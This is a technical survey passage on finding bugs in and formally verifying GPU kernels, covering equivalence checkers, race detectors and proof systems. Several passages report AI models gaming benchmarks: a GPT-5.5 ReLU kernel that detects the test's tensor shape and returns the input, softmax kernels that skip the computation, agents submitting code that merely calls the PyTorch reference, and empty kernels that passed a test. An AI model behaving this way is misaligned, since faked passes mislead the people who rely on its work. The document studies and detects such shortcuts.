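Some tests miss a bug simply because they never try a value that triggers it. Seven of the 82 bugs require an input that the usual random generators rarely or never produce. The Hardshrink bug appears only when a number is exactly at the threshold, and other kernels mishandle special labels that mark elements to ignore.

Another 11 bugs depend on conditions that tests keep fixed while varying the numbers in the tensors. In one kernel from the Triton-distributed library, each block adds its part of a sum to a shared output cell that the code never initializes to zero, so the test passes if the memory happens to contain a zero. Other bugs in this group appear only with a different memory layout or parameter setting.

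A kernel can also return the right output but corrupt other data. In flash-linear-attention, one kernel for the squared-ReLU function processes 4,096 elements per block and always writes all 4,096 results. If the output has only 64 elements, those 64 are correct, but the kernel also overwrites 4,032 elements' worth of other memory. A test that compares only the output tensor cannot detect this. Racer found six bugs of this kind.

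In six further cases, the formula is wrong but the error is smaller than the tolerance. A normalization kernel in FlagGems has to recover the variance v of its data from a stored value r:

```
stored value     r = 1 / sqrt(v + eps)
correct          v = 1 / r^2 - eps
kernel           v = 1 / r^2 + eps
```

The small constant eps prevents division by zero. Because of the wrong sign, the kernel returns v + 2 · eps instead of the variance v. If eps is 0.00001 and the variance is 1, the error is 0.002%, which can easily pass for rounding error in a test. If the variance is also 0.00001, the kernel returns three times the correct value.

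The remaining 52 bugs are weaker evidence against testing. Comparing results with an independent reference, in the right configuration, would expose 40 of them. The libraries' tests miss these 40 because they never run the faulty code, use a reference with the same mistake, or omit the comparison. Of the other 12, seven are reads past the end of an array, four are data races, and one changes unused padding.

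Vu and Tan estimate that a tester who could try every possible input would find 47 of the 82 bugs, namely those 40 and the seven that need special values. They based this estimate on their judgment of each bug, not on an experiment. Other kinds of tests may catch some of the remaining 35. For example, filling memory with random numbers before each run would reveal many uninitialized cells.

Only six of the bugs produce errors small enough to fall within the tolerance. This fits the argument in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) that standard tests are weak mainly because of the cases they cover, and less because of the exact tolerance. The paper notes that some results are wrong under any tolerance, such as a finite value where the reference returns NaN, or an answer that changes from run to run. It recommends testing for these failures directly and also varying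 the tensor shapes.

### Shortcuts in kernels written by language models

Some kernels written by language models pass a test by skipping the computation. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a ReLU kernel written by GPT-5.5. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others unchanged. KernelBench uses inputs between 0 and 1, so the correct output is always identical to the input. GPT-5.5's kernel checks whether the tensor has the shape used in the test and, if so, returns the input. It passed with a reported speedup of 374 times.

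Zhang and colleagues repeated each test with the inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1, which exposed shortcuts and other dependence on the usual inputs in 11.6% of the problems. An equivalence checker could refute the ReLU kernel with the single input −1, but only if the set of valid inputs V includes negative numbers. If somebody had copied V from the test, the kernel would be equivalent to the reference on V.

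Softmax kernels that skip the computation entirely have also passed because the tolerance was too loose. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) reports two, both generated for a KernelBench task with rows of 393,216 numbers. The tolerance there is 4,000 times as large as a typical correct output. A separate cheating detector missed them because it looks for calls to existing libraries, and these kernels made none. A comparison of formulas would reject them at any output cell, because the correct formula, an exponential divided by a sum of exponentials, is never zero.

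A test can also fail when the optimized kernel is correct. *An Empirical Study of Issues in GPU Kernel Libraries for LLM Systems* (2026) describes one such failure, a mismatch caused by rounding in the reference.

### One output location and every input

Dirigo chooses one output location and compares the two formulas there for every input, whereas an ordinary test chooses one input and compares every output location. Dirigo's approach is useful if a wrong kernel is usually wrong at most locations for some input. Its developers call this assumption the output-space hypothesis.

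The half-summed column from the introduction is a good example. Suppose the column has only four numbers, t0 to t3, and the program applies GELU to their sum and then adds a constant b. The candidate's loop stops after two numbers instead of four:

```
Reference    GELU(t0 + t1 + t2 + t3) + b
Candidate    GELU(t0 + t1) + b
```

The usual random inputs don't reveal the mistake, but the solver can choose other numbers. With t0 = t1 = 0 and t2 = t3 = 1, the candidate computes GELU(0), which is 0, and the reference computes GELU(2), which is about 1.95. Since the same loop produces every output, Dirigo finds the mistake whichever location it tries first.

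Fixing the location also makes the formulas simpler. Dirigo treats threads that follow the same path as a group, with the thread number as a variable, instead of running each thread separately. Suppose thread t of block b writes to position 256b + t. Then only thread 232 of block 3 can write to position 1,000. Dirigo substitutes these numbers for t and b, which turns the remaining address calculations into constants. It then works backwards through the earlier operations until only input values remain. Finally, Z3 searches for an input that makes the two formulas differ.

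Dirigo has ready-made formulas for PyTorch operations, so the reference can be ordinary PyTorch code. The candidate can combine several of these operations in one kernel or divide the work among a different number of blocks.

Z3 treats functions such as tanh as uninterpreted, so a counterexample may assume values that the real function never takes. Dirigo therefore looks for an input that makes the two programs' outputs differ greatly, and runs both programs on it. If Dirigo left a shared first step, such as a convolution, out of the comparison, it must also find an input for which that step produces the numbers in the counterexample. It does this with PyTorch's automatic differentiation, which calculates how a change in the input affects the result. Dirigo counts a difference as a bug only if the run confirms it. The run did not confirm the difference for 221 programs, some of which may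 still be wrong.

### What Dirigo found in AI-written kernels

The 6,988 programs come from an archive produced by the AI CUDA Engineer, a system from Sakana AI. They solve KernelBench tasks that combine three to six PyTorch operations, and all had passed differential testing. Dirigo had two minutes to run each program symbolically and four minutes to compare formulas.

| Result | Programs | Share |
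|---|---|---|
| Bug | 600 | 8.6% |
| Equal at every location checked, with at least five checked | 3,341 | 47.8% |
| Timeout | 1,175 | 16.8% |
| Unsupported | 1,872 | 26.8% |

The bugs are of very different kinds. The next table also shows how many of the same programs triggered a report from NVIDIA's Compute Sanitizer, which watches a real run for errors in memory access and synchronization:

| Kind of bug | Programs | Reported by Compute Sanitizer |
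|---|---|---|
| Data race or misplaced barrier | 220 | 220 |
| Exchange of values within a warp that involves inactive or missing threads | 73 | 14 |
| Out-of-bounds access or uninitialized memory | 81 | 58 |
| Wrong result | 226 | 3 |

Adding Compute Sanitizer to the usual test would therefore have caught almost half of the bugs without an equivalence checker. But the sanitizer would have missed nearly all the programs that compute the wrong function, because such programs can still follow every memory and synchronization rule.

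The 8.6% rate does not apply to language models in general. The archive contains many near-copies, and the 600 faulty programs cover only 68 tasks. Of these programs, 135 drop, add or reorder an operation, and all 135 belong to three tasks. The archive also dates from 2025, so it contains no work by current models. The rate may also be too low for the archive itself, because it leaves out any bugs in the programs that Dirigo could not settle. Among programs with one of the first two results, 15% were faulty.

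### How far a few locations can be trusted

For the 226 programs with wrong results, Dirigo's developers checked more locations in random order. In all but 13 programs, the error appeared at every location they sampled. The first location alone revealed 218 of the errors. This is good evidence that the common mistakes in this archive affect most of the output.

The 226 errors are weaker evidence about the 3,341 programs that passed. The search checked a limited number of locations, so the errors it found would tend to be widespread even if errors confined to a few locations were common. Still, there is some reason to expect few of those, because the ordinary test had already compared every output location, though only on a few inputs. It would have missed an error at one location only if the error didn't appear on any of those inputs.

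Dirigo checks output locations in an order chosen to find errors sooner. It starts with those written by the first and last threads of the first and last blocks, and by threads at the boundary between two warps. It then tries at least one location for each different path through the code, followed by the ends of each output tensor and finally random positions. The two rarest errors affected about 0.3% and 0.1% of locations. Dirigo found them after checking 32 and 1,289 locations in this order, while checking the output from the beginning had not reached them after 668 and 9,083.

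Dirigo can also prove equivalence for the whole output by checking every location, and it did so for 1,646 programs. Its developers estimate from short runs with 40 parallel threads that a full check would take less than an hour for 58% of the programs without a known bug. The slowest would take up to 61,440 hours, or seven years. Finding bugs is much faster, with 97.3% of the bug reports coming within two minutes.

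Racer and Dirigo therefore attach different meanings to similar results:

| | Racer | Dirigo |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel passes | Every compared output is equal for all real inputs in the tested configuration | At least five output locations are equal for all real inputs, and every location for 1,646 programs |
| The formulas differ | An exact calculation confirms the counterexample | A run of both programs confirms a large difference |
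| Kernels left without a result | 21% | 44% |

A pass from Racer is stronger evidence of correctness than a pass from Dirigo, but Dirigo's counterexamples are closer to what a user would call a bug. An exact calculation can reject a kernel over a harmlessly rounded constant, but such rounding cannot cause a large difference in a real run. By default, Dirigo also treats the exact version of GELU as equal to a common approximation, and standard functions as equal to their faster, less accurate versions, even though these substitutions change the results slightly.

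The last row is not a fair comparison because the two tools ran on different code. A kernel counts as proved for Racer if any one of several configurations succeeds, while Dirigo had a fixed time limit for each program.

### Comparisons between the tools

Vu and Tan directly compared the tools on the 82 bugs from their study. Volta detected nine and Compute Sanitizer 18, and neither detected any of the four races. The comparison shows that Racer finds bugs the other two miss, but it doesn't show whether they find bugs Racer misses, because every bug in the set came from the Racer study. Racer did not expose all 82 automatically, since six required a person to read the code.

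Volta stopped at an instruction it does not support in 41 cases. Driscoll and colleagues had added the instructions their own benchmarks needed, but production libraries use many more. Volta also failed in three cases where the two kernels divided the work among blocks differently, and in four where a program consisted of several launches. The comparison measures only bug detection, so it does not show how many of Racer's 1,698 proofs Volta could have reproduced, or how fast.

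Dirigo's developers did not run Volta, so the estimate that an extended Volta could handle about 242 of the 6,988 programs is an untested calculation from Volta's stated limits. They write that Volta's code is not public and that it passes its formulas to Z3, but the August 2026 version of the Volta paper, which they cite, contradicts both statements. It links to the code and describes Volta's own comparison procedure, adding that an SMT solver might become necessary if the formulas involved more kinds of operations. Vu and Tan obtained the tool without trouble.

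### Comparing kernels before compilation

A third checker, from the company Gimlet Labs, works at a higher level than PTX. *Tensor Algebra Equivalence Checker* (Taneja, St. John and Serrino, 2026), presented at the array programming workshop ARRAY, describes early work on the tool. It takes a PyTorch or Triton program, breaks its tensor operations into formulas about single numbers, and uses Z3 to compare them with the formulas of the original program.

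The tool proved 16 optimized kernels equivalent on the first level of KernelBench, whose 100 tasks each consist of a single operation. It also confirmed two bugs in kernels that had passed numerical tests. In one case, a constant had lost some digits in 32-bit format, causing an error about a hundredth of the usual tolerance. Whether this is a bug depends on the definition of equality, because the two functions differ over the real numbers but the rounding may be harmless.

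Working above PTX makes the formulas simpler, because the Triton compiler has not yet assigned work to individual threads or inserted barriers. The proof therefore does not cover errors the compiler makes in these steps. Taneja and colleagues call the method practical for kernels without loops, which they say language models commonly produce. The usual Triton kernel for multiplying large matrices has a loop that adds up the products piece by piece, so their claim does not cover it.

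## Asynchronous copies, atomics and weak memory

GPUVerify can check just one order of execution because it assumes that threads communicate only across barriers. The fastest recent kernels break this assumption by sending copies and matrix multiplications to separate hardware units, which run while the threads continue. Other kernels also break it by communicating through atomic operations or flags in memory.

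### Fetching and computing at the same time

In a traditional kernel, all threads of a block load a tile of data, wait at a barrier, and then compute. In a warp-specialized kernel, producer warps load the next tile while consumer warps compute on the current one. *Verification of Producer-Consumer Synchronization in GPU Programs*, by Sharma, Bauer and Aiken (2015), reports that warp-specialized kernels run up to four times as fast as optimized traditional kernels.

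On recent NVIDIA GPUs, a thread issues a large copy and a unit called the Tensor Memory Accelerator carries it out. The newest tensor cores also work independently of the thread that starts them. A thread can therefore race with itself, for example by starting a matrix multiplication and reading the result before the tensor core has finished (Akeley, Ikarashi and Ragan-Kelley, *Exo-GPU*, 2026).

These kernels often synchronize through mbarriers, barriers stored in shared memory. An mbarrier tracks the number of pending arrivals and the number of bytes still in transit. Threads reduce the first count as they arrive, and the copy unit reduces the second when a transfer finishes. Once both counts are zero, the waiting threads continue and a new round begins.

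### Overwriting a buffer too early

The code below simplifies an example by Wu and colleagues and adds a second buffer. Both buffers start empty.

```
Producer warp                     Consumer warp
for i = 0, 1, 2, ...              for i = 0, 1, 2, ...
    b = i % 2                         b = i % 2
    wait for empty[b]                 wait for full[b]
    start copy: tile i -> buf[b]      start multiplying buf[b]
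    (when done: signal full[b])       (when done: signal empty[b])
```

Tiles 0 and 2 share a buffer, so two orderings must hold for every i:

- The copy of tile i finishes before the multiplication of tile i starts reading.
- The multiplication of tile i finishes reading before the copy of tile i + 2 starts writing.

Suppose the producer doesn't wait for `empty[b]`. Let each tile be a single number (5, 7 and 9), and let the consumer add them instead of multiplying. The correct sum is 21. If the consumer is late to read tile 0 after it arrives, tile 2 may already have replaced it, in which case the sum is 9 + 7 + 9 = 25. The kernel can still pass its tests if the consumer usually reads each tile before it is replaced.

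The same error occurs if the consumer signals `empty[b]` right after starting the multiplication. The instructions are in the right order, so a checker that treats each instruction as finished before the next one starts would accept the kernel. A checker must record the start and completion of an operation as separate events and prove that the last read of tile i comes before the first write of tile i + 2.

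Wu and colleagues found an error of this kind in a matrix multiplication kernel from the compiler TileLang. The kernel overwrote its inputs while the tensor cores were still using them. In a kernel from FlashMLA, a library of attention kernels, threads reused a shared buffer without a barrier. This kernel passed all 1,534 tests on a real GPU, but 637 of them failed when the team added a delay before the last read.

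### Weft and named barriers

Sharma, Bauer and Aiken's race detector, Weft, handles an older mechanism called named barriers. Each of the GPU's processors has 16 of them. A warp can wait at a named barrier or register its arrival and continue, which suits a producer that has more data to fetch. This makes deadlock possible, for example when two warps each wait at a different barrier for the other to arrive.

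Weft simulates one execution of a block and records which operations synchronize in each round of each barrier. From this it builds a graph of which operations must happen before others. It then checks that each round of a barrier must end before any thread can register for the next. If so, every execution groups the operations into the same rounds, so the graph is valid for all executions. Two conflicting accesses race if no path in the graph connects them.

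Sharma, Bauer and Aiken prove that this method misses no errors and raises no false alarms for kernels with fixed branches and addresses. Their tool, Weft, checked 26 kernels and found bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years. It covers only shared memory within one block, ignores atomics, and does not compare outputs with a reference.

### How byte counts can end a round early

Weft's check works because the number of missing arrivals at a named barrier only falls. The byte count of an mbarrier can also rise, because the producer announces each transfer. Suppose the consumer needs two tiles of 8,192 elements each, A and B, and the producer announces them separately:

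| Step | Arrivals missing | Elements in transit |
|---|---|---|
| The round begins | 1 | 0 |
| The producer arrives and announces A | 0 | 8,192 |
| The copy of A finishes | 0 | 0 |

Both counts are now zero, so the round ends before the producer has announced B, and the consumer may read B's buffer before the data arrive. If the producer announces B before the copy of A finishes, the count rises to 16,384 and the round ends only after both copies. Whether the kernel works therefore depends on timing, a problem the producer can avoid by announcing both tiles at once.

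SentryWard (Wu and colleagues, November 2026) extends Weft's method to mbarriers. It checks whether any group of updates could happen first and bring both counts to zero before the round's other updates have happened. The number of such groups can grow exponentially, so SentryWard turns the search into a minimum-cut problem, a standard graph problem with fast algorithms. Wu and colleagues prove that, under SentryWard's model of PTX, a kernel passes the synchronization check exactly when no execution misuses a barrier and all executions assign each barrier operation to the same round.

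SentryWard then uses the graph to check that every pair of conflicting accesses is ordered, including pairs from the same thread. It also checks that the kernel doesn't free a piece of tensor memory, which is special storage for the tensor cores, while an operation is still using it.

### How SentryWard compares outputs

In a kernel that passes these checks, each read can get its value from only one write. SentryWard repeatedly replaces reads with those values until every output is a formula over the inputs. It then compares these formulas with a PyTorch reference, treating values as real numbers.

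To save time, SentryWard keeps long sums in compact form. Suppose the reference adds the products A[t,k] · B[k,j] for k from 0 to 127, and the kernel adds them in two tiles of 64, with k = 64i + r. The products have the same form, so it remains to show that the kernel includes each k exactly once. SentryWard represents index k by the power x^k and compares two polynomials:

```
(1 + x^64) * (1 + x + ... + x^63)  =  1 + x + x^2 + ... + x^127
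```

If the kernel added one product twice, that product's power would have the coefficient 2. For the online softmax, SentryWard uses built-in loop invariants, so it may fail on other kinds of running calculation. It uses a single template to describe threads that do the same work. Making the output eight times as wide changed the verification time by less than 10% for matrix multiplication, softmax and one kind of attention kernel.

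The team tested SentryWard on 189 configurations of kernels from 12 libraries and compilers, all for NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs:

| Result | Configurations |
|---|---|
| Verified | 105 |
| Possible error in synchronization or memory use, or undefined behavior | 64 |
| Unsupported because of data-dependent control flow | 17 |
| Not proved equal to the reference | 2 |
| Analysis limit reached | 1 |

Successful proofs took a median of 14.9 seconds. Nine of the 189 configurations had no PyTorch reference. In the two cases where the equality proof failed, the team confirmed by hand that the kernels were wrong for some permitted inputs.

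Of the 64 possible errors, 13 are variants of FlashAttention kernels with one of two problems, so there are fewer than 64 separate bugs. Not all of them produce wrong results today. For example, one kernel from NVIDIA's CUTLASS library may free tensor memory before a read has finished, but a recent version of the CUDA compiler happens to insert the missing wait. Still, developers confirmed and fixed problems in CUTLASS, FlashMLA, FlashInfer and vLLM.

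The same checks can make kernels faster. The team deleted synchronization instructions one at a time and kept each deletion if the kernel still passed the synchronization and memory checks. This removed 37.7% of the synchronization that 95 kernels executed. Among the 83 kernels that changed, the median speedup was 1.0% and the largest was 15%.

SentryWard's proofs hold for one launch configuration at a time and ignore rounding. They also depend on the team's reading of NVIDIA's PTX manual.

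### Exo-GPU starts from a sequential program

Exo-GPU is a programming language in which a kernel is a sequential program with annotations for which threads run which steps and where they synchronize. The programmer starts with a simple version and optimizes it through a series of rewrites. The compiler checks that each rewrite preserves the sequential result, ignoring the annotations. It then checks that the final version gives the same result in parallel as in sequence, a property Akeley and colleagues call sequential-parallel equivalence. Together, these checks establish that the optimized parallel kernel gives the same result as the simple program.

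In the last step, the compiler runs the program on an abstract machine. Each memory location holds a record of what has accessed it and which threads can rely on those accesses being complete, instead of a number. The record distinguishes ordinary instructions from asynchronous ones because a barrier may wait only for the ordinary ones. In one of the team's examples, two blocks synchronize correctly for their ordinary reads, but one block's tensor core is still reading its input when the other block overwrites it.

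The team wrote matrix multiplications in Exo-GPU that reached over 80% of the H100 GPU's theoretical peak on large matrices. The final check took 2 seconds for matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, 16 seconds for 2,048 and 128 seconds for 4,096, so doubling both dimensions multiplies the time by eight. Like SentryWard, the check covers only the sizes it runs on.

Exo-GPU does not yet support Blackwell's tensor cores. The team also had to mark two correct rewrites as unsafe because the compiler could not prove them. Its main restriction is that kernels must be written in Exo-GPU, whereas SentryWard can check compiled PTX from any source, including a language model.

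### When the order of atomic operations matters

Bardsley and Donaldson, in *Warps and Atomics*, give a histogram as an example of harmless atomic operations. Each thread reads a value t and atomically adds 1 to the counter B[t]. The final count is the initial count plus the number of additions, whatever their order and even if the integer wraps around. A checker can therefore combine all the additions into one formula, as long as no thread uses the counter's value in the meantime.

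Code that uses the old value returned by an atomic addition is harder to check. When threads take their output positions from a shared counter, any of them may get the first position, so no single formula describes what that position will contain. The check has to cover every order in which the threads can update the counter, and someone has to decide whether all the resulting outputs are correct.

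Sometimes the order of atomic operations affects which thread does the work but not the result. NVIDIA's sample programs for drawing the Mandelbrot set use a counter to hand out work, because some parts of the image take much longer than others. In a simplified version, a thread that receives the number i computes element i and writes it to position i. GPUVerify can prove that this version has no races by assuming only that the counter never returns the same number twice. This assumption ignores overflow. It also doesn't specify which numbers the counter returns, so it isn't enough to prove that the threads compute every element.

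After fixing two bugs, Bardsley and Donaldson verified 15 of 22 kernels that use atomic operations. Four of the failures were graph searches that are correct only under complicated conditions on their input.

Rounding makes even the final sum of floating-point atomic additions depend on their order. If three threads atomically add 2^24, 1 and 1 to a 32-bit float that starts at 0, the result may be 2^24 or 2^24 + 2. A kernel with no data race can therefore return different bits on the same input, and a proof that treats floats as real numbers does not capture this variation.

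In split-K matrix multiplication, several blocks each compute part of a sum. Exo-GPU's version uses the Tensor Memory Accelerator to add the parts in global memory. SentryWard models some of these bulk additions but excludes general atomic instructions, and Volta excludes all atomics.

### A flag that arrives before the data

So far, every example has assumed that all threads see a write as soon as it happens. GPUs do not guarantee this, a property known as weak memory. The standard illustration is a message-passing test, in which `data` and `flag` both start at 0:

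```
Thread 1            Thread 2
data = 1            a = flag
flag = 1            b = data
```

If the four steps simply interleave, thread 2 can never end with a = 1 and b = 0, because thread 1 writes the data before the flag. Under weak memory, thread 2 may read the new flag but the old data.

The programmer can prevent this by marking the write to `flag` as a "release" and the read as an "acquire". A thread that acquires the flag then sees everything the other thread wrote before releasing it. On a GPU, both operations have a scope, such as one block or the whole GPU. With block scope, the repair works only if the two threads are in the same block.

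Ordinary barriers avoid weak-memory problems because they both make threads wait and make earlier writes visible to them. Weak memory matters when threads communicate in other ways, such as through a flag that one block sets for another.

*GPUMC* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that explores every execution the memory model allows, each exactly once. It distinguishes executions by which write supplies the value of each read and by the order of writes to each location. The message-passing test has three executions if the scopes of the release and acquire include both threads, and four if they do not. GPUMC checks for data races, scopes that are too narrow, barrier divergence and violated assertions, and it can widen a scope automatically. It unrolls loops only a fixed number of times.

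| Task | Threads | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Find the first scope error in programs of about 250 lines | 8 to 100 | 0.5 seconds to 6 minutes |
| Show that three locks and a barrier have no data race | 6 to 12 | 28 to 500 seconds |
| Explore all 4.2 million executions of a small test | 22 | 94 minutes |

GPUMC can find an error quickly because it may stop before exploring every execution. In the small test, each additional thread roughly doubles the number of executions, so a full search is infeasible for a block of 128 threads that communicate in this way. The method suits short synchronization routines, and it does not compare a kernel with a reference.

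SentryWard also does not model weak memory. It assumes that every write is visible immediately and does not check fences, the instructions that enforce the order in which writes become visible, so it could accept a kernel that lacks a necessary fence. Warp-specialized kernels need fences too, for example when a thread writes to shared memory and a tensor core then reads the data. Exo-GPU's compiler inserts these fences automatically, following NVIDIA's written documentation. Racer models the completion of asynchronous copies, but Volta's model has no asynchronous synchronization, so Volta cannot check kernels that use it.

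## Proofs that cover all sizes, written by people or language models

Volta, Racer and SentryWard prove kernels equal for one launch configuration at a time, so a proof for 4,096 columns does not cover 4,100. A deductive proof treats the size as an unknown number n, so one proof covers every n. But a person or language model has to write a specification of what the kernel should compute, an invariant for each loop, and often lemmas, which are smaller statements used in the main proof. These loop invariants must describe values as well as the addresses each thread accesses, while the invariants GPUVerify guesses mostly describe addresses.

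### Giving threads permission to use memory

VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs, checks proofs that users write as annotations in the code. According to *KernelArmor*, it translates the annotated program into a verification language called Viper and uses Z3 to check the result. VerCors uses a form of separation logic, which tracks which threads may use each memory location. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) explains that a thread needs a permission of 1 to write to a location and any positive fraction to read it. The permissions for one location never add up to more than 1. If one thread can write to a location, no other thread can access it, so a verified program has no data races.

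Suppose the softmax kernel introduced at the start runs in one block of n threads, where n can be anything from 1 to 128. Let x_j be the initial value of `in[j]`, and treat floats as real numbers. In simplified notation, the proof for thread t looks like this:

```
Before:     t may read in[t] and may write e[t] and out[t]

e[t] = expf(in[t])
            now e[t] = exp(x_t)
barrier
            t gives up:  permission 1 for e[t]
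            t receives:  permission 1/n for each of e[0], ..., e[n-1],
                         and the fact that e[j] = exp(x_j) for every j
total = 0
for k = 0, ..., n-1
            invariant:   total = exp(x_0) + ... + exp(x_(k-1))
    total = total + e[k]
out[t] = e[t] / total

After:      out[t] = exp(x_t) / (exp(x_0) + ... + exp(x_(n-1)))
```

At the barrier, each of the n threads receives 1/n of the permission for every element, so the total is still 1. Every thread may then read the whole array, but none may write to it. Each thread's proof can also use e[j] = exp(x_j), because the proof for thread j established it before the barrier. Without the barrier, thread t would have permission to read only e[t], and the proof would fail.

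The invariant holds at k = 0, when the sum has no terms. Each iteration adds exp(x_k), so `total` is the full sum at the end. This argument works for all 128 sizes. The permissions also rule out aliasing, because the caller has to supply permission 1 for every element of `out` and a fraction for every element of `in`, which is impossible if the arrays overlap.

Real kernels are harder to verify because they use indices such as row * N + col, which multiply two unknowns. No algorithm can decide every statement about such products, so users have to add hints, and even then VerCors may fail to verify a correct program.

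### ProofWright: annotations by a language model

ProofWright has a language model write the VerCors annotations. If VerCors rejects them, the model revises them using the error message. Few public examples of VerCors code exist, so Chatterjee and colleagues gave the model about 12,000 words of documentation, annotated kernels and examples of corrected errors. The model also keeps a guide to what has worked and updates it after successful proofs.

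The team tested this on 100 kernels, which Claude Sonnet 4 had written for the tasks in level 1 of KernelBench:

| Result | Kernels |
|---|---|
| Memory safety and freedom from races proved | 74 |
| Proof failed because of unstable solver behavior | 17 |
| The model found no suitable permissions, or VerCors lacked a feature | 9 |

The process took about three minutes per kernel on average. Without the guide, the model verified no kernels when it had only the documentation, and 13 when it also had the ten examples that the guide's first version was based on.

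In one unstable case, a loop added four products in each iteration. VerCors could not prove that the memory accesses were in bounds, but it succeeded when the team removed two of the products. The team completed the original proof by manually limiting which facts the solver could use at that point.

A safety proof also depends on its preconditions. The model often fixes the number of threads per block, for example at 256, to make the proof easier. Chatterjee and colleagues checked that the preconditions were not trivially unsatisfiable, but not that they were as general as possible. One of their examples is a sigmoid kernel by GPT-4.1 with a race that tests miss. The first thread of each block helps with the elements left over when the length is not a multiple of four. In the code as printed, two blocks can write to the same element only if each block has one or two threads, so a precondition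 of 256 threads per block would exclude the race without any change to the kernel.

ProofWright can also compare a kernel with its PyTorch reference, in four steps:

1. An ordinary program extracts the reference's operations and translates them into definitions for Rocq, a proof assistant.
2. The language model writes a second Rocq definition, which describes how the kernel computes the result.
3. The model proves in Rocq that the two definitions always agree.
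4. The model translates the result into a VerCors annotation, and VerCors proves that the kernel satisfies it.

No tool checks the translation from Rocq to VerCors in the last step, so the team validated it by hand. In the paper's ReLU example, the Rocq proof correctly shows that (x + |x|) / 2 equals ReLU, since the numerator is 0 for negative x and 2x otherwise. But the printed annotation and kernel both use x + |x| / 2, which gives 3 instead of 2 for x = 2. VerCors would not flag the error, because the kernel matches its annotation. This may only be a slip in the printed example, but a reviewer would have to catch the same mistake in a real proof.

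The full comparison succeeded for 14 kernels, all element-wise, meaning each thread computes one output from the matching input. For three loss functions, ProofWright proved the element-wise part but not the sum that follows. Its translation to VerCors cannot yet express the invariants needed for sums across threads, and VerCors does not support tensor cores.

*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) relies less on a model's translation because it uses a fixed procedure to translate part of CUDA into the proof assistant Lean. It uses VerCors to prove safety.

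### Kuiper: writing the kernel and proof together

ProofWright starts from finished CUDA code. In the language Kuiper (Martínez, Köpcke and colleagues, 2026), the programmer instead writes a kernel together with its proof, and the system then generates the CUDA code. Kuiper builds on F*, a language with dependent types (types that can contain values). The type of a matrix includes its dimensions, so the multiplication function accepts only an m × k matrix and a k × n matrix.

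In the simplest version, each thread may read both inputs and write one cell of the output. Its loop invariant is that `sum` equals the total of the first l terms for that cell. Kuiper then combines the threads' results into a statement about the whole output, so a candidate that computed only the first block's cells would fail.

The same proof covers different dimensions, number types and memory layouts. Martínez and colleagues also verified a matrix multiplication kernel that uses two levels of tiling and tensor cores. Its speed is competitive with NVIDIA's cuBLAS, so a kernel with a general proof can still be fast.

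For floating point, Kuiper uses a relation, written ≈, between a float and the real number it stands for. If x ≈ r and y ≈ s, then x + y ≈ r + s, where the float addition rounds and the real addition is exact. The floats (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) therefore approximate the same real number.

The relation does not limit the error. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) describes a matrix product in which each output is the sum of about a million terms. Adding the terms from left to right gave results that differed from PyTorch's by up to 53.5. Kahan summation, which tracks rounding errors and corrects for them, reduced the difference to about 0.03. Both versions satisfy the same Kuiper specification.

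Martínez and Sorensen had agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 write verified Kuiper kernels for all 100 tasks in level 1 of KernelBench. The tasks include running sums, the kind of computation for which GPUVerify's developers had to write barrier invariants by hand. Most of the work went into reusable components. Once the agents had built these, a typical task took 60 to 150 lines. After verifying one loss function, they needed about 60 lines for each of three others.

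People still guided the design of the larger components and reviewed every solution. Early on, the agents submitted fake solutions, such as Python code that just called the PyTorch reference. A few proofs about which threads can access which resources are still missing, and the kernels are not yet as fast as hand-tuned CUDA.

Optimization can also make the proof harder. *Source-to-Source Transformations for GPU Code Generation* (2026) points out that Kuiper users have to prove the final, optimized program. It presents OptiGPU, which aims to give similar guarantees with less proof work.

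### Proofs about PTX in Lean

Kuiper proofs apply to Kuiper code and rely on its translation to CUDA being correct. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (Koska, Koska and Koska, 2026) models PTX directly. Its model covers asynchronous copies, atomic operations and weak memory, all of which Volta leaves out.

In the model, a read may at first return any value. Rules based on NVIDIA's memory model then exclude executions in which a read returns a value it could not have received. A proof must show that every remaining execution that finishes gives the specified result.

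Suppose two blocks, each with one thread, share a counter that starts at 0. Each thread atomically adds 1 to the counter and uses the old value as its job number. Job 0 sets x to 1, and job 1 sets y to 2. Either thread may get either job, but the rules for atomic operations imply that one addition reads 0 and the other reads 1. Every finished execution therefore ends with x = 1, y = 2 and the counter at 2. The proof for this 15-instruction kernel is 876 lines long.

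Koska and colleagues also verified larger kernels, including these:

| Kernel | PTX instructions | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Simple matrix multiplication | 42 | 1,923 |
| FlashAttention with one thread per output | 67 | 2,045 |
| Routing tokens to two small subnetworks, in three launches | 120 | 5,722 |
| Matrix multiplication with asynchronous copies and tensor cores | 98 | 16,973 |

These proofs cover whole families of sizes. In the last kernel, the length of each sum can be any multiple of 16 from 32 upwards. The proofs averaged 75 lines per instruction across all the verified kernels, and several recent language models helped write them. The kernels are simpler than production code, and the team wrote the PTX by hand because optimized compiler output is harder to reason about.

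### RESOLVE: proving the mathematics and testing the rest

A deductive verifier can handle a new GPU instruction only after somebody has modeled it. Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026), in *RESOLVE*, therefore use proofs for the mathematics and tests for the parallel execution. Their system processes both the candidate and the reference in three steps:

1. It runs the kernel repeatedly on the same input, delays some memory accesses, and rejects the kernel if any bit of the result changes.
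2. A language model rewrites the kernel with as little parallelism as possible, often for a single thread. The new version must produce the same bits in every test.
3. The model translates this version into Kuiper, again with identical bits in every test. It then proves that the Kuiper program satisfies a specification derived from the reference alone.

The tests need no tolerance because they only compare versions that should round the same way. The proof connects the candidate to the reference, which may round differently. However, only the proof covers all inputs. If the original kernel fails on an input missing from the tests, the rewritten version may not contain the mistake. The tests also use fixed tensor sizes, so RESOLVE loses the general coverage that a proof of the original kernel could provide.

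The team had GPT-5.6 Sol write candidates for the 100 level 1 tasks. Fifteen matched the reference bit for bit, and two were empty kernels that had passed the benchmark's own test. Another 14 went through the whole process, which took a median of 143 minutes per kernel, and 11 succeeded. Two of the three failures needed operations that Kuiper did not support. The third replaced an exponential with a polynomial approximation, which is a different function over the reals.

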